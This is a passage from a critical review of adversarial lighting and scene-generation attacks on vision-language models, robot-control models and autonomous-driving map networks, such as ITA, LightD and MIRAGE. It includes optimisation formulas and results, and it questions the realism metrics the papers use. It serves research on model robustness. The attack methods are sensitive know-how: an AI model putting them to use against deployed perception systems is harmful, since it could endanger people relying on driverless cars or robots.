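The lamps are not fully physical either, because the point p in ITA's formula is a position in the picture and has no depth. If a real lamp were one metre from a dog and nine metres from the wall behind it, the wall would get about 1/81 as much light as the dog, because light weakens with the square of the distance. But where the dog's ear meets the wall in the photograph, ITA's formula gives both sides of the edge the same brightness. The formula also doesn't specify whether the lamp is in front of the dog, which would light its face, or behind it, which would leave a silhouette.

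IC-Light has to resolve such questions itself. The result may be convincing, but the 12 numbers don't specify where to put a lamp, and the lighting IC-Light produces could change if the camera moved. *Training-Free Multi-View Extension of IC-Light for Textual Position-Aware Scene Relighting* (2025) notes that IC-Light was trained only on 2D images and has no mechanism for keeping light consistent between views.

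The allowed settings also favour dark lighting patterns. COCO photographs are often 640 by 480 pixels, and at that size even three lamps of the largest radius leave about two-thirds of the pattern below a tenth of peak brightness. If IC-Light follows the pattern closely, random lamps will mostly produce dark scenes with a few bright patches. The random column would then measure how well CLIP performs on scenes lit by spotlights at night, which is reasonable to test but covers only a small part of the lighting in which cameras are used.

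### From labels to captions and answers

Liu and colleagues also gave the relit photographs to models that write captions and answer questions. GPT-4 graded how well each caption matched the picture and whether each answer was correct. The scores below are percentages, given first for the original photographs, then for those relit with random lamps, and then for those relit with optimised lamps.

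| Model | Captions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79 / 69 / 64 | 68 / 59 / 48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72 / 69 / 62 | 64 / 50 / 43 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70 / 66 / 54 | 45 / 40 / 19 |
| BLIP-2 with CLIP encoder | 75 / 67 / 61 | 63 / 48 / 38 |
| BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP encoder | 75 / 70 / 62 | 54 / 51 / 33 |
| InstructBLIP with EVA-CLIP encoder | 77 / 69 / 63 | 68 / 57 / 44 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as a transfer attack, since the search never used the captions or answers. But all six models use the type of image encoder that the search attacked, OpenAI's CLIP in the first four and EVA-CLIP in the other two. The results show that disrupting an encoder's output also affects the language model that uses it, but not that the same light would mislead a model with a different encoder.

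EVA-CLIP looked fairly robust in the labelling test, where it lost 14 points under optimised lamps, but the two models built on it lost 21 and 24 points when answering questions. Counting zebras or reading a clock requires much more detail than picking "zebra" from 80 labels. Shadows can hide such details, and a generator can redraw them badly.

Some of the lost points may not reflect model errors, because relighting can change the correct answer. If IC-Light darkens a street, a model may reasonably mention night in its caption, but it will lose points if the caption is graded against the original photograph. Asking only questions whose answers don't depend on lighting, such as how many dogs there are, would avoid part of this problem, as long as the dogs remain visible.

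### LightD: from a coloured light to a pattern

*Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the search much more freedom than ITA does. Its attack, LightD, first shows the photograph to GPT-4o, which chooses two colours and a direction from fixed lists. A simple program then draws a light image that fades from one colour to the other in that direction, for instance from amber on the left to black on the right. IC-Light uses this image in place of a background and relights the photograph to match.

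Yang and colleagues say they use GPT-4o to choose light that suits the scene, but they prompt it for light that will "effectively obscure the details in the image" and suggest black as an option. A person might also write a worse caption for a picture lit this way. The choice of starting light had little effect on the finished attack, which was almost as strong when it started from random colours.

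LightD then improves the light in two steps, both of which use gradients from the target model. The first step adjusts the two colours and the weight that sets how much of the image each one fills. With three numbers per colour, that makes seven numbers, and the result is still a fade between two colours. The second step adjusts the light image L itself, pixel by pixel:

L ← L + α · sign( ∇J )

∇J measures how a change to each pixel of L would affect the objective J, and α is the size of each step. J rises as the target model's output moves away from the correct text and as the CLIP similarity between the relit picture and the original increases. To calculate the gradient, LightD resizes the light image to five sizes, relights the photograph with each version, and combines the results. For a light image of 512 by 512 pixels, each step would adjust 786,432 numbers.

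For the main caption tests, Yang and colleagues attacked three models on 1,000 photographs from each of three collections. One of the scores they report, CIDEr, compares the word sequences in a model's caption with those in captions people wrote for the same picture. It gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the collection, such as "fire hydrant", than to common ones, such as "there is a". Higher scores are better, and good captions can score above 1. On COCO, LightD lowered CIDEr from 1.094 to 0.211 for CLIPCap, from 1.355 to 0.502 for BLIP, and from 1.330 to 0.811 for BLIP-2. It also lowered the share of correct answers to questions from 87% to 58% for BLIP and from 57% to 40% for BLIP-2.

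An older attack, SemanticAdv, shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture without using a relighting model. When Yang and colleagues adapted it to the same task, it lowered BLIP-2's CIDEr score to 0.835, nearly as far as LightD did (0.811). LightD's lead is much larger for the other two models.

To find out which step matters most, Yang and colleagues ran each one separately against BLIP-2 on COCO.

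| Light | CIDEr | Fall from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 1.330 | – |
| Adjusted settings only | 1.136 | 0.194 |
| Adjusted light image only | 0.868 | 0.462 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.519 |

Adjusting the settings alone produces 37% of the full attack's damage, and adjusting the light image alone produces 89%. The 37% includes any damage IC-Light does regardless of the light chosen, because the comparison doesn't include relighting without optimisation. A light that can be described as a fade between two colours therefore lowers BLIP-2's score by at most 15% in this test, compared with 39% for the full attack.

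The second step is stronger because it can change each pixel of the light image separately, but this also makes the light image less like real light. Someone could try to recreate the first step's result with two coloured lamps, but the second step may add patches, stripes or faint texture that no ordinary lamp produces. The published formulas set no limit on how far the light image may move from the original fade. A projector could put such a pattern on a wall, but the result might look quite different because IC-Light treats the pattern as a hint about the surroundings.

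IC-Light is a neural network too, so carefully chosen input can also mislead it. The gradient runs from BLIP-2 back through IC-Light to the pixels of the light image. IC-Light was not trained for the attack, but the second step can still find a pattern that makes it alter an object's colour or outline. BLIP-2 might then describe the altered object correctly but still score low, because the reference captions describe the original.

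An experiment on resizing gives a little evidence that the pattern is not purely fine-grained. CIDEr fell to 0.954 when LightD used one size of light image, to 0.836 with three sizes, and to 0.811 with five. Resizing disturbs pixel-scale texture, so averaging over several sizes should favour broader patterns, and it made the attack stronger. But using more sizes also means relighting the photograph more often, which may just give a steadier gradient. As with the adversarial fog, a more direct test would be to remove the fine detail, here by blurring the finished light image and relighting the photograph with it.

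### Newer attacks and newer models

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, attacked the same four CLIP models on the same 300 photographs without any relighting model. Their program lays a half-transparent coloured triangle over the picture. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best candidates, searches for the nine numbers that set the triangle's position, size, shape and colour. The triangle's size is limited to at most about 5% of the picture.

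A small triangle cut accuracy to 29% for OpenCLIP, 23% for Meta-CLIP, 36% for EVA-CLIP and 11% for OpenAI CLIP. ITA, which relights the whole scene, had left EVA-CLIP at 84%. Since the triangle lowers accuracy far more, these models' weakness is not specific to realistic light. Zhao and colleagues don't report results for random triangles, and their search has no penalty for visual change, so the comparison with ITA is uneven.

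The digital triangle also imitates a lamp poorly. Blending a black surface's pixel value of 10 equally with white raises it to about 132. A lamp multiplies the light a surface already reflects, so doubling the light on that surface would raise the value to only about 20, ignoring the camera's processing. Zhao and colleagues also projected triangles onto real objects with a torch.

The models rank differently under the two attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models resist relighting somewhat better, and the largest, EVA-CLIP, lost the least accuracy under both. But OpenCLIP, the smallest, lost the most under ITA and kept the second-highest accuracy under the triangle attack. Meta-CLIP and OpenAI CLIP have the same basic design and size, yet one lost 17 points under random lamps and the other lost 26, so training data probably matters as much as size.

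Wrong answers are easier to recognise in robot models, because the robot either completes its task or fails. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applied a single soft lamp and the CMA-ES search to models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. One of these models, OpenVLA, failed 23.5% of its tasks in normal light. Averaged over four groups of tasks, it failed 38% under random lamps and 63% under optimised ones. The method doesn't use a diffusion model to redraw the scene, so IC-Light's errors can't explain the result. However, the lamp is still a bell-shaped spot with no height or distance.

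Other researchers have since used lighting attacks on machines that move through or act in a room. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* alters the indoor lighting around agents that follow directions in everyday language through a building. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) report that a spotlight optimised without access to the robot models' internals reduced their success rate to zero.

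The vision-language models tested in ITA and LightD are old: BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 date from 2023, and LLaVA-1.6 from early 2024. Zhao and colleagues still used them in 2026 to keep their results comparable. Evidence on newer models comes from benchmarks that darken the scene without searching for the lighting that causes the most errors. In *SynDORBench* (2026), which includes Google's Gemma 3, no model reached an F1 score of 0.8 at night, although many did so comfortably by day. F1 accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The smaller Gemma models usually beat the larger ones, but some mid-sized models showed signs of overtaking the smaller ones at night.

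Darkness, like dense fog, can remove the information a model needs. If the model recovers when the picture is brightened, the information was still there. Night-vision enhancement brought modest gains for several models in *SynDORBench*. *DarkQA* (2025), which simulates how a camera records dim indoor scenes, found that brightening gave unstable results. For some questions, the detail may already have been lost in the dark, or the brightening may have damaged it.

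## Searching a driving-scene generator for misleading shadows and wet roads

When a model draws a map of the road, a tester can compare each line with the real kerb, which is a more specific check than grading a caption or a steering angle. Driverless cars usually rely on maps that record lanes and kerbs to the centimetre, but these are expensive to label by hand and soon go out of date. In online map construction, a network draws the map from the car's sensor data during the drive. Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto are among the companies that use it, according to *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

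The network takes pictures from cameras around the car and returns a map of lines seen from above. It labels each line as a lane divider, a road boundary or a pedestrian crossing, and gives it a confidence score. A planner then uses the map to choose a path. If the network misses a boundary, the path may run off the road, and if it detects one that isn't there, the car may brake or swerve unnecessarily. Some companies combine maps from many cars, and Lou and colleagues warn that one car's error could then mislead others.

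*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, by Wang, Song and colleagues, presents MIRAGE, which searches a driving-scene generator for shadows, wet surfaces and road textures that make MapTR, a widely used mapping network, draw the wrong map. It is the most developed search of this kind. Shadows and water don't move a kerb, so the correct map stays the same as long as the generator keeps the kerb in the picture.

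### How MIRAGE changes a scene

MIRAGE uses MagicDrive, a latent diffusion model that draws the views from six cameras for a given road layout. Left to itself, MagicDrive would invent a new street. MIRAGE therefore encodes six real photographs as a latent code z, changes it by a small amount δ, adds noise n, and has MagicDrive remove the noise:

x′ = decode( denoise( a(z + δ) + bn, m ) )

The fixed numbers a and b set the amount of noise. Only the last 6 of MagicDrive's 20 denoising steps run, so cars and buildings stay roughly where they were. The road layout m guides every step, which should keep the kerbs and lane lines in place.

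The search adjusts δ in 30 steps, using gradients backpropagated from MapTR through MagicDrive. In the main experiments, every value in δ must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. To hide boundaries, the search lowers MapTR's confidence in all its candidate lines and scatters their points. To create a false boundary, it takes the candidates nearest a chosen place, such as 6 metres ahead, and pushes MapTR to report them as a boundary across the road.

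An optional term steers the change towards a named effect. The measure uses CLIP's lists of numbers for pictures and phrases:

1 − cos( V(x′) − V(x), T )

V(x′) − V(x) is the change in CLIP's embedding of the picture, and T is its embedding of a phrase such as "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface". The term is smallest when the change points in the same direction as T. Because T represents the whole phrase, the term can also reward making the picture look more like a road. Subtracting CLIP's embedding of "a road" from T would isolate the shadows better. A further penalty discourages distorted cars, warped buildings and unnatural skies.

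MIRAGE can adjust far more numbers than TACTIC, which had about eight for an entire drive. MagicDrive builds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which normally uses four numbers for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. At that rate, six pictures of 800 by 424 pixels take 127,200 numbers, which MIRAGE fits separately to each scene. MIRAGE also changes each camera's code separately, and nothing explicitly requires a shadow in the front view to continue correctly into the next view.

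Wang and colleagues first tried searching the encoded text prompt, but dropped this because it altered the whole scene rather than only the road surface. Rain and low sun also alter whole scenes, so the changes MIRAGE looks for are often closer to a stain or a patch of shade than to a change in the weather.

### What happened to the maps and the planned paths

The main tests used 100 scenes for each goal from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving filmed with six cameras. For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran an ordinary pixel attack, which could change each colour value by up to a tenth of its range, and their own version of Lou and colleagues' roadside patch.

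| Attack | Hiding: fall in boundaries detected | Hiding: paths off the road | Inventing: change in boundaries per scene | Inventing: paths that stop or swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | 72.0% | 55% | −1.82 | 25% |
| Roadside patch | 19.2% | 39% | −0.06 | 5% |
| MIRAGE | 57.7% | 52% | +1.88 | 33% |

MIRAGE cut the average number of detected boundaries per scene from 8.14 to 3.44. The comparison with the patch attack is uneven because Wang and colleagues chose their scenes at random, while Lou and colleagues designed their attack for forks and merges, where MapTR tends to draw one side of the road as a mirror image of the other.

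The paper describes MIRAGE as the only method that invented boundaries, but the table gives a net count, boundaries added minus boundaries removed. The search for an invented boundary also suppresses competing lines, so an attack that draws one false boundary and erases three real ones would score −2. The pixel attack made a quarter of the planned paths stop or swerve, so it may have drawn some false boundaries that don't show up in the net count. A better measure would be how often a boundary appeared at the chosen place.

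The planner finds the path across a grid with the lowest total penalty, where an empty square adds 1, a lane divider 50 and a boundary 200. Since even a boundary has a finite penalty, there should always be a path to the goal. Most of the paths in the last column are therefore probably swerves of more than 3.5 metres, not the emergency stops that Wang and colleagues warn about.

The paper also reports that MIRAGE corrupted 96% of the planned paths when it hid boundaries. A path counts as corrupted if its cost is at all higher than on the clean map. The patch scored 95% on the same measure, and 87% in the test of inventing boundaries, where it barely changed the number of boundaries. Hiding obstacles should not raise the cost of the lowest-cost path, so the increase must come from lines that the attack moved or added.

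Wang and colleagues don't report how often the planned path left the road in these scenes before the attack. Their only off-road rates for unaltered pictures, which reach 28%, come from scenes they selected because MapTR did worst on them. A clean rate for the tested scenes matters because planned paths can leave the road without an attack. In Lou and colleagues' simulation of a bright flashlight at the roadside, the planned path crossed a real road boundary in 10% of clean scenes, in 22% when they chose the flashlight's position by random sampling, and in 27% when they optimised it. Both methods had 400 queries to the mapping network. Random sampling thus produced 12 of the 17 percentage points that the optimised attack added to the clean rate.

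Wang and colleagues then tested the altered pictures on VAD, a driving model that plans a path directly from camera images and was not used in the search. MIRAGE's boundary-hiding pictures moved VAD's path over the next three seconds by an average of 0.54 metres. The pixel attack and the patch each moved it by 0.46 metres, although one had hidden 72% of MapTR's boundaries and the other 19%. Much of the movement may therefore be VAD's response to any disturbance. For the pictures meant to invent boundaries, the three attacks' averages were within 2 centimetres of each other, so the evidence that the attacks transfer to VAD is weak.

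### Filtering the pictures

If MIRAGE worked through a faint pixel pattern, compressing or smoothing the pictures should undo it. Wang and colleagues tried JPEG compression, a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) and DiffPure (which adds noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it). The table shows the average number of boundaries that MapTR detected after each defence. On clean pictures, the averages were 8.14 in the hiding test and 8.97 in the inventing test.

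| Pictures | No filter | JPEG | Median | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack, hiding | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| MIRAGE, hiding | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |
| MIRAGE, inventing | 10.89 | 10.76 | 10.29 | 9.42 |
| Patch, inventing | 8.91 | 8.97 | 8.94 | 8.96 |

The filters brought back 54% to 81% of the boundaries that the pixel attack had hidden, but only 19% to 36% of those hidden by MIRAGE. The last row is a rough control because the patch had almost no effect in the inventing test. Filtering those pictures left the count nearly unchanged, so the filters themselves do little harm.

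Machiraju and Balasubramanian didn't test their fog this way. The test makes a purely fine-grained pattern unlikely at MIRAGE's main setting, but it doesn't show that the pattern is a shadow. Each number in the latent code affects a block of pixels, so MIRAGE's changes tend to be broad enough to survive JPEG compression whether or not they look like anything. Filtering also can't restore a kerb that MagicDrive has smeared or erased. Neither search took the filters into account, and a pixel attack optimised to survive compression would probably have lost less of its effect.

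DiffPure removed more than three-quarters of the false boundaries that MIRAGE created. A real shadow should survive DiffPure, which is meant to return a picture to the range of natural images. Wang and colleagues suggest that DiffPure smooths away boundary-like features but leaves the shadows and textures that hide real boundaries. If so, the false boundaries, at least, depend on details that another diffusion model tends to remove.

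### Shadow, faint pattern or damage from redrawing

Wang and colleagues argue that MIRAGE finds natural variation. MagicDrive learned from real driving footage, so they think codes close to a real scene represent the same place under other plausible conditions. Two vision-language models also rated most of the pictures as realistic.

The main results come from searches that were not steered towards shadows or water. These searches hid 57.7% of boundaries and produced 1.88 false ones per scene. Steering towards shadows hid the same 57.7%, although it changed the pictures more, typically by 12 levels out of 255 compared with 7.6 without steering. Steering towards a wet road lowered the share to 53.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that realism does not weaken the attack. Another explanation is that the steering added shadows to a change that was already causing the errors.

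Steering led MapTR to detect slightly more false boundaries, with the average gain rising from 1.88 per scene to 2.10 with shadows and 2.15 with a wet road. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shadow's straight edge can look like a boundary. That is plausible, and it would be a weakness in MapTR if the edge still looked like a shadow. If MagicDrive had instead drawn something a person would take for a kerb, MapTR's detection would be correct for that image.

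A smaller experiment on three scenes varied the limit on δ and measured the visible change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A PSNR of 40 decibels corresponds to a typical difference of about 2.5 levels. In the table, the PSNR reported for searches without steering is converted to levels.

| Limit on δ | Hidden | Hidden, steered to shadow | Typical change when hiding | Invented | Invented, steered to shadow | Typical change when inventing |
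|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 45.5% | 45.5% | 2.3 levels | 12.5% | 20.8% | 3.0 levels |
| 0.3 | 59.1% | 54.5% | 5.5 levels | 29.2% | 25.0% | 8.3 levels |
| 0.5 | 54.5% | 59.1% | 7.6 levels | 45.8% | 58.3% | 11.7 levels |
| 1.0 | 77.3% | 72.7% | 18.5 levels | 41.7% | 54.2% | 24.1 levels |

The percentages are consistent with totals of only 22 and 24 detections, so a single boundary changes a percentage by more than 4 points. The rise from 45.8% to 58.3% with shadow steering amounts to three extra detections.

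Even so, shadows are a hard way to explain the first row. A shadow that darkened the road by 40 levels could cover only about 0.3% of the picture before the typical change reached 2.3 levels. A fainter shadow could cover more, but it would be barely visible. The result looks more like a conventional adversarial attack, which combines many tiny changes.

Another possibility is that redrawing damaged the pictures. Wang and colleagues don't specify the reference picture for PSNR. MagicDrive's code probably holds 48 times fewer numbers than the pictures it represents, so a redrawn scene is unlikely to match the camera's photograph to within 2 or 3 levels. The reference may instead be the same scene redrawn with δ at zero. In that case, redrawing could have hidden many boundaries before the search began. That would also explain why the hidden share changes so little between limits of 0.08 and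 0.5.

However, redrawing can't easily explain the results for both goals. It should affect the number of boundaries in about the same way whichever goal the search has, but at the smallest limit the number fell by 45.5% for one goal and rose by 12.5% for the other. Unless the scenes differed greatly, changes of 2 or 3 levels were enough to alter MapTR's output substantially in either direction.

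The study has no control that redraws the scene with δ at zero, and no baseline that uses a random δ of the same size. Redrawing the finished scene with new noise would also help, because the search keeps the noise n fixed and may have fitted δ to that one pattern. Darkening the same places in the original photographs, without using MagicDrive, would test the shadows themselves.

MapTR can also fail badly without any search. Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied fixed image effects to nuScenes pictures in *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* MapTR's mean average precision fell from 50.3 out of 100 on clean pictures to 38.5 in fog, 22.7 in low light and 3.8 in snow. Hao and colleagues attribute the snow result to snow covering the road, so the pictures may no longer show the lines. Their camera tests include neither shadows nor wet roads, so they can't serve as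 the random baseline that MIRAGE lacks.

### Keeping a search within what the generator has learned

Some other searches limit the edit more directly. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving tests, describes CADiffusion, which disrupts lane detection while using a mask to confine changes to part of a road picture and an edge map to preserve the road's shape. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) combines masks with written prompts for conditions such as fog, glare, rain and snow to find pictures in which an object detector fails. The prompt records which condition the generator was asked to draw, whereas a change in MIRAGE's latent code doesn't identify a condition.

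The best evidence on what happens without a constraint comes from *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026), which searches for dangerous events rather than weather. It uses world models, which generate video of what might follow a driver's or robot's actions. It searches for starting noise that produces outcomes such as a collision, and a vision-language model scores whether the outcome appears in the video. For Vista, a driving world model, the noise consists of 921,600 numbers.

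Seo and colleagues penalise noise that random sampling would be very unlikely to produce. A random list with this many numbers almost always has a Euclidean length between 958 and 962, so the penalty grows as the length moves away from 960. They also penalise correlations between the numbers and an uneven mix of coarse and fine patterns. MIRAGE limits the size of each number in δ but has no similar check on the pattern the numbers form together.

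To test the penalty, Seo and colleagues built a simple simulated car whose steering command reverses at random a fifth of the time. They knew the car's exact rules, so they could work out which of 5,000 runs could end in failure. With the penalty, the search found most of the possible failures and rarely generated one in a run where none could happen. Without it, these false alarms were common. Taking the worst of ten random samples avoided most false alarms but missed many of the rarer real failures. These results support using a search, provided that something keeps it within the generator's usual range.

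Even then, the result is plausible only relative to the generator. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be physically plausible, since a world model can produce flawed video from ordinary noise.

A generator's samples also don't show how often something happens in real driving. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven video world models the start of 200 real drives, had each model generate 16 continuations of every drive, and measured quantities such as the distance to the car ahead. If a model had the right odds, the real value would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 17, so it would come first or last in 2 cases out of 17, or 11.8%. It came first or last in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model, and in 51% for Vista. The benchmark tests motion, not the frequency of shadows or wet roads, but it shows that a model can learn from real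 driving and still give the wrong odds.

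## How realism has been measured and what the scores show

A generator trained on real driving data can still produce impossible images, so researchers have tried to measure realism separately, using judgments from people, image-quality scores and, more recently, judgments from vision-language models. These methods mostly measure perceptual realism, meaning whether an image looks natural. They don't measure how often a condition occurs, since an image of a very rare storm can still look natural. They also give little evidence about physical plausibility, and label preservation needs its own tests.

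### Asking people

Machiraju and Balasubramanian showed their adversarial fog to ten people who had not seen the sunny originals, using real photographs of fog around Zurich as a control. On average, about 48% found the adversarial fog realistic enough compared with the real fog, and 43% thought it was better than ordinary CycleGAN fog when they had to choose between the two. For fog from DistanceGAN, another translation network, the figures were 44% and 48%. Machiraju and Balasubramanian conclude that the quality is comparable, because nearly half the participants approved.

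Ten people are too few to settle that. If five out of ten approve of a picture, the share of all viewers who would approve could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81% (the 95% confidence interval). The preference test is just as uncertain. If 70% of all viewers preferred ordinary fog, about 35% of random samples of ten would still include four or more people who prefer the adversarial fog. The reported 43% is therefore consistent with either no loss of quality or a clear loss. Each participant probably judged several pictures, since ten people can't split 48 to 52. Using more pictures would measure these ten people's opinions more precisely, but not how far other people's opinions differ from theirs.

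The study also doesn't report how often participants accepted the real Zurich fog. The 48% acceptance rate for generated fog would be excellent if the rate for real fog were 55%, but poor if it were 95%. The pictures were only 128 pixels square, which hides small flaws, and came from the setting Machiraju and Balasubramanian had chosen for its good image quality. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the fog generated without the steering term seems visibly better.

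Li and colleagues ran a larger study of TACTIC, their search for harmful weather styles. They asked 34 people, 22 students and 12 from industry, to compare 80 pairs of pictures, each with one real and one synthetic road scene. TACTIC, DeepRoad, DeepTest and the driving simulator PreScan each supplied 20 of the synthetic scenes. Participants could choose the more realistic picture, or answer that both or neither looked realistic.

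Li and colleagues report that people could not distinguish the synthetic scene from the real one in 44% of TACTIC's pairs and 41% of DeepRoad's. People found the real picture more realistic in 94% of pairs for DeepTest's image filters and 86% for PreScan. The gap between learned translation (TACTIC and DeepRoad) and filters is too large to be explained by sampling error, but sampling error could explain the three-point difference between TACTIC and DeepRoad, because each percentage comes from at most 680 answers about the same 20 pictures.

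DeepRoad applies a fixed translation without any search, so the near-tie is evidence that searching for harmful weather didn't make TACTIC's pictures look much worse. The evidence is weak because the two methods use different generators, and a better generator could have made up for a search that damaged the pictures. The study could have tested this by showing people random styles from TACTIC's own generator beside the optimised ones, but it didn't. It also covers few pictures per condition. If Li and colleagues divided TACTIC's 20 scenes evenly among its five conditions, only four showed rain, the condition in which the search produced large steering errors and random styles almost never did.

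In the second part of the study, the participants saw the 80 synthetic scenes again and labelled each one as rain, sunshine, night, fog, snow by day, snow at night or "image unrealistic". TACTIC and DeepRoad again did better than the other two methods. Unlike a question about realism, this one can identify images that look natural but show the wrong condition, such as a sharp picture of a dry street, which is useless as a test of rain. Neither question was about whether the road still bends the same way, so the answers don't show that the original steering angle is still correct.

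### Scores calculated from pixels

Some scores, such as the structural similarity index (SSIM), compare the edited picture with the original. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical pictures. Machiraju and Balasubramanian measured an SSIM of 0.51 between sunny frames and ordinary CycleGAN fog, and 0.52 for fog from a generator trained to mislead AutoPilot. SSIM is a weak measure of realism here because fog should change the picture, so an accurate rendering of dense fog would score far below a picture with no fog added.

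BRISQUE and NIQE are no-reference scores, which means they need only the edited picture. Both begin by rescaling every pixel value I:

m = (I − μ) / (σ + 1)

Here μ is the average of the surrounding pixels and σ is their standard deviation. In good photographs, the values of m usually form a roughly bell-shaped curve, and noise, blur and heavy compression change its shape. BRISQUE turns measurements of that shape into a quality score, using a model trained on people's ratings of distorted photographs. NIQE uses no ratings and measures how far the picture's statistics are from those of a collection of good photographs. Lower scores are better for both.

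The rescaling removes most of the effect of smooth lighting. Suppose a skin pixel has a value of 150, and the pixels around it have an average of 140 and a standard deviation of 9. Then m is (150 − 140)/(9 + 1), or 1. If the light halves, the three values become 75, 70 and 4.5, and m falls only to 5/5.5, or 0.91. Moving a soft lamp from one side of a face to the other would have a similarly small effect, and so would smoothly varying light that no lamp could produce. BRISQUE and NIQE can therefore reveal damage to an image's texture, but they are poor tests of its lighting.

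Zhang and colleagues calculated both scores for their relit faces. In the table, ε is the limit on how much each lighting coefficient could change.

| Light | CelebA, NIQE | CelebA, BRISQUE | VGGFace2, NIQE | VGGFace2, BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.23 | 33.48 | 5.01 | 41.70 |
| Random, ε = 0.4 | 4.35 | 34.24 | 5.04 | 41.74 |
| Random, ε = 0.8 | 4.92 | 38.10 | 5.37 | 43.63 |
| Optimised, ε = 0.1 | 4.17 | 33.24 | 4.94 | 41.32 |
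| Optimised, ε = 0.2 | 4.27 | 34.38 | 4.95 | 41.65 |
| Optimised, ε = 0.4 | 4.83 | 39.87 | 5.35 | 45.23 |
| Optimised, ε = 0.8 | 5.70 | 44.68 | 6.18 | 47.53 |

NIQE on CelebA rises from 4.23 to 5.70 under the strongest light, a clear drop in quality. Smooth light alone should hardly affect the score, so the likely cause is damage to texture. Brightening a dark cheek amplifies its noise, and pixels that reach pure black or white lose their detail.

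At ε = 0.1, the optimised faces score slightly better than the untouched photographs. Relighting can't make a real photograph more real, so differences this small don't measure naturalness. Scores also vary between the two collections. Untouched photographs from VGGFace2 have a NIQE of 5.01, which is worse than the 4.92 for CelebA faces under strong random light. Since a real photograph and an obviously altered one can both have a NIQE of about 5, scores are comparable only within a collection.

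Optimised light at ε = 0.4 and random light at ε = 0.8, for example, move the coefficients by roughly similar amounts on average. Their NIQE scores are almost equal, at 4.83 and 4.92 on CelebA and 5.35 and 5.37 on VGGFace2. BRISQUE is slightly worse for the optimised light on both datasets. Image quality seems to depend mainly on how much the light changes, and less on whether it was optimised. The optimised light still harmed face recognition more, so some of the advantage of optimising came with little loss of measured quality.

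Yang and colleagues used NIQE to support their claim that LightD's pictures look natural. These are the results on COCO.

| Task and target model | Clean pictures | After LightD |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, CLIPCap | 9.53 | 8.65 |
| Captions, BLIP | 5.79 | 9.78 |
| Captions, BLIP-2 | 9.52 | 8.35 |
| Questions, BLIP | 5.79 | 5.72 |
| Questions, BLIP-2 | 9.52 | 8.24 |

Yang and colleagues tested 13 combinations of task, model and picture collection, and in nine of them the attacked pictures scored better on NIQE than the clean ones. IC-Light redraws the whole picture and may smooth away the grain and compression marks found in photographs from the web. That smoothing would improve the NIQE score even if every shadow were wrong, so the better scores are poor evidence that the attack made real photographs more natural.

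The clean column is strange too. All five rows use ordinary COCO photographs, yet their average NIQE score is about 9.5 for two of the models and 5.79 for BLIP. Random samples of 1,000 photographs should not differ so much. Perhaps Yang and colleagues resized the photographs to suit each model before scoring them, which would change how neighbouring pixels relate and therefore the NIQE score. Inconsistent resizing might also explain why LightD's pictures score 9.78 when the attack targets BLIP's captions and 5.72 when it targets BLIP's answers. The paper doesn't explain either difference.

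If something as incidental as picture size can change NIQE by almost four points, small differences in the score mean little. Yang and colleagues report a NIQE of 8.35 when the search starts from colours chosen by GPT-4o and 8.48 when it starts from random colours, and they take this as support for using GPT-4o.

NIQE is also a poor test of colour, because standard implementations first convert the picture to greyscale. SemanticAdv, the older attack that shifts the hue of the whole picture, can turn a red bus green. In the COCO caption tests, its pictures got slightly better NIQE scores than the clean ones for all three models.

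### Vision-language models as judges

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate ITA's relit photographs on a four-point scale, considering visual naturalness, physical consistency and how likely the picture was to be adversarial. The table gives the average scores for ITA and the two older lighting attacks they compared it with, for pictures made to attack each version of CLIP.

| Pictures | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
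|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Random lamps | 2.56 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.33 |
| Optimised lamps (ITA) | 2.11 | 2.15 | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| Natural Light Attack | 2.32 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| Shadow Attack | 2.11 | 1.91 | 2.03 | 1.78 |

Liu and colleagues describe ITA's naturalness as high, but its scores are much closer to those of the older attacks than to those of clean photographs. For OpenCLIP, ITA ties with the Shadow Attack and scores below the Natural Light Attack.

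Most of the drop in score comes from relighting the photograph at all. Random lamps account for 71% to 94% of the drop from clean pictures to optimised ones, depending on the target model. The extra drop from the search is hard to measure. Random lamps don't depend on the target model, so the four sets of randomly relit pictures should score about the same, but their scores range from 2.24 to 2.56. That 0.32 spread is larger than the average gap of 0.26 between random and optimised lamps. The optimised pictures scored lower in all four comparisons, though, so the search probably makes them look somewhat less natural.

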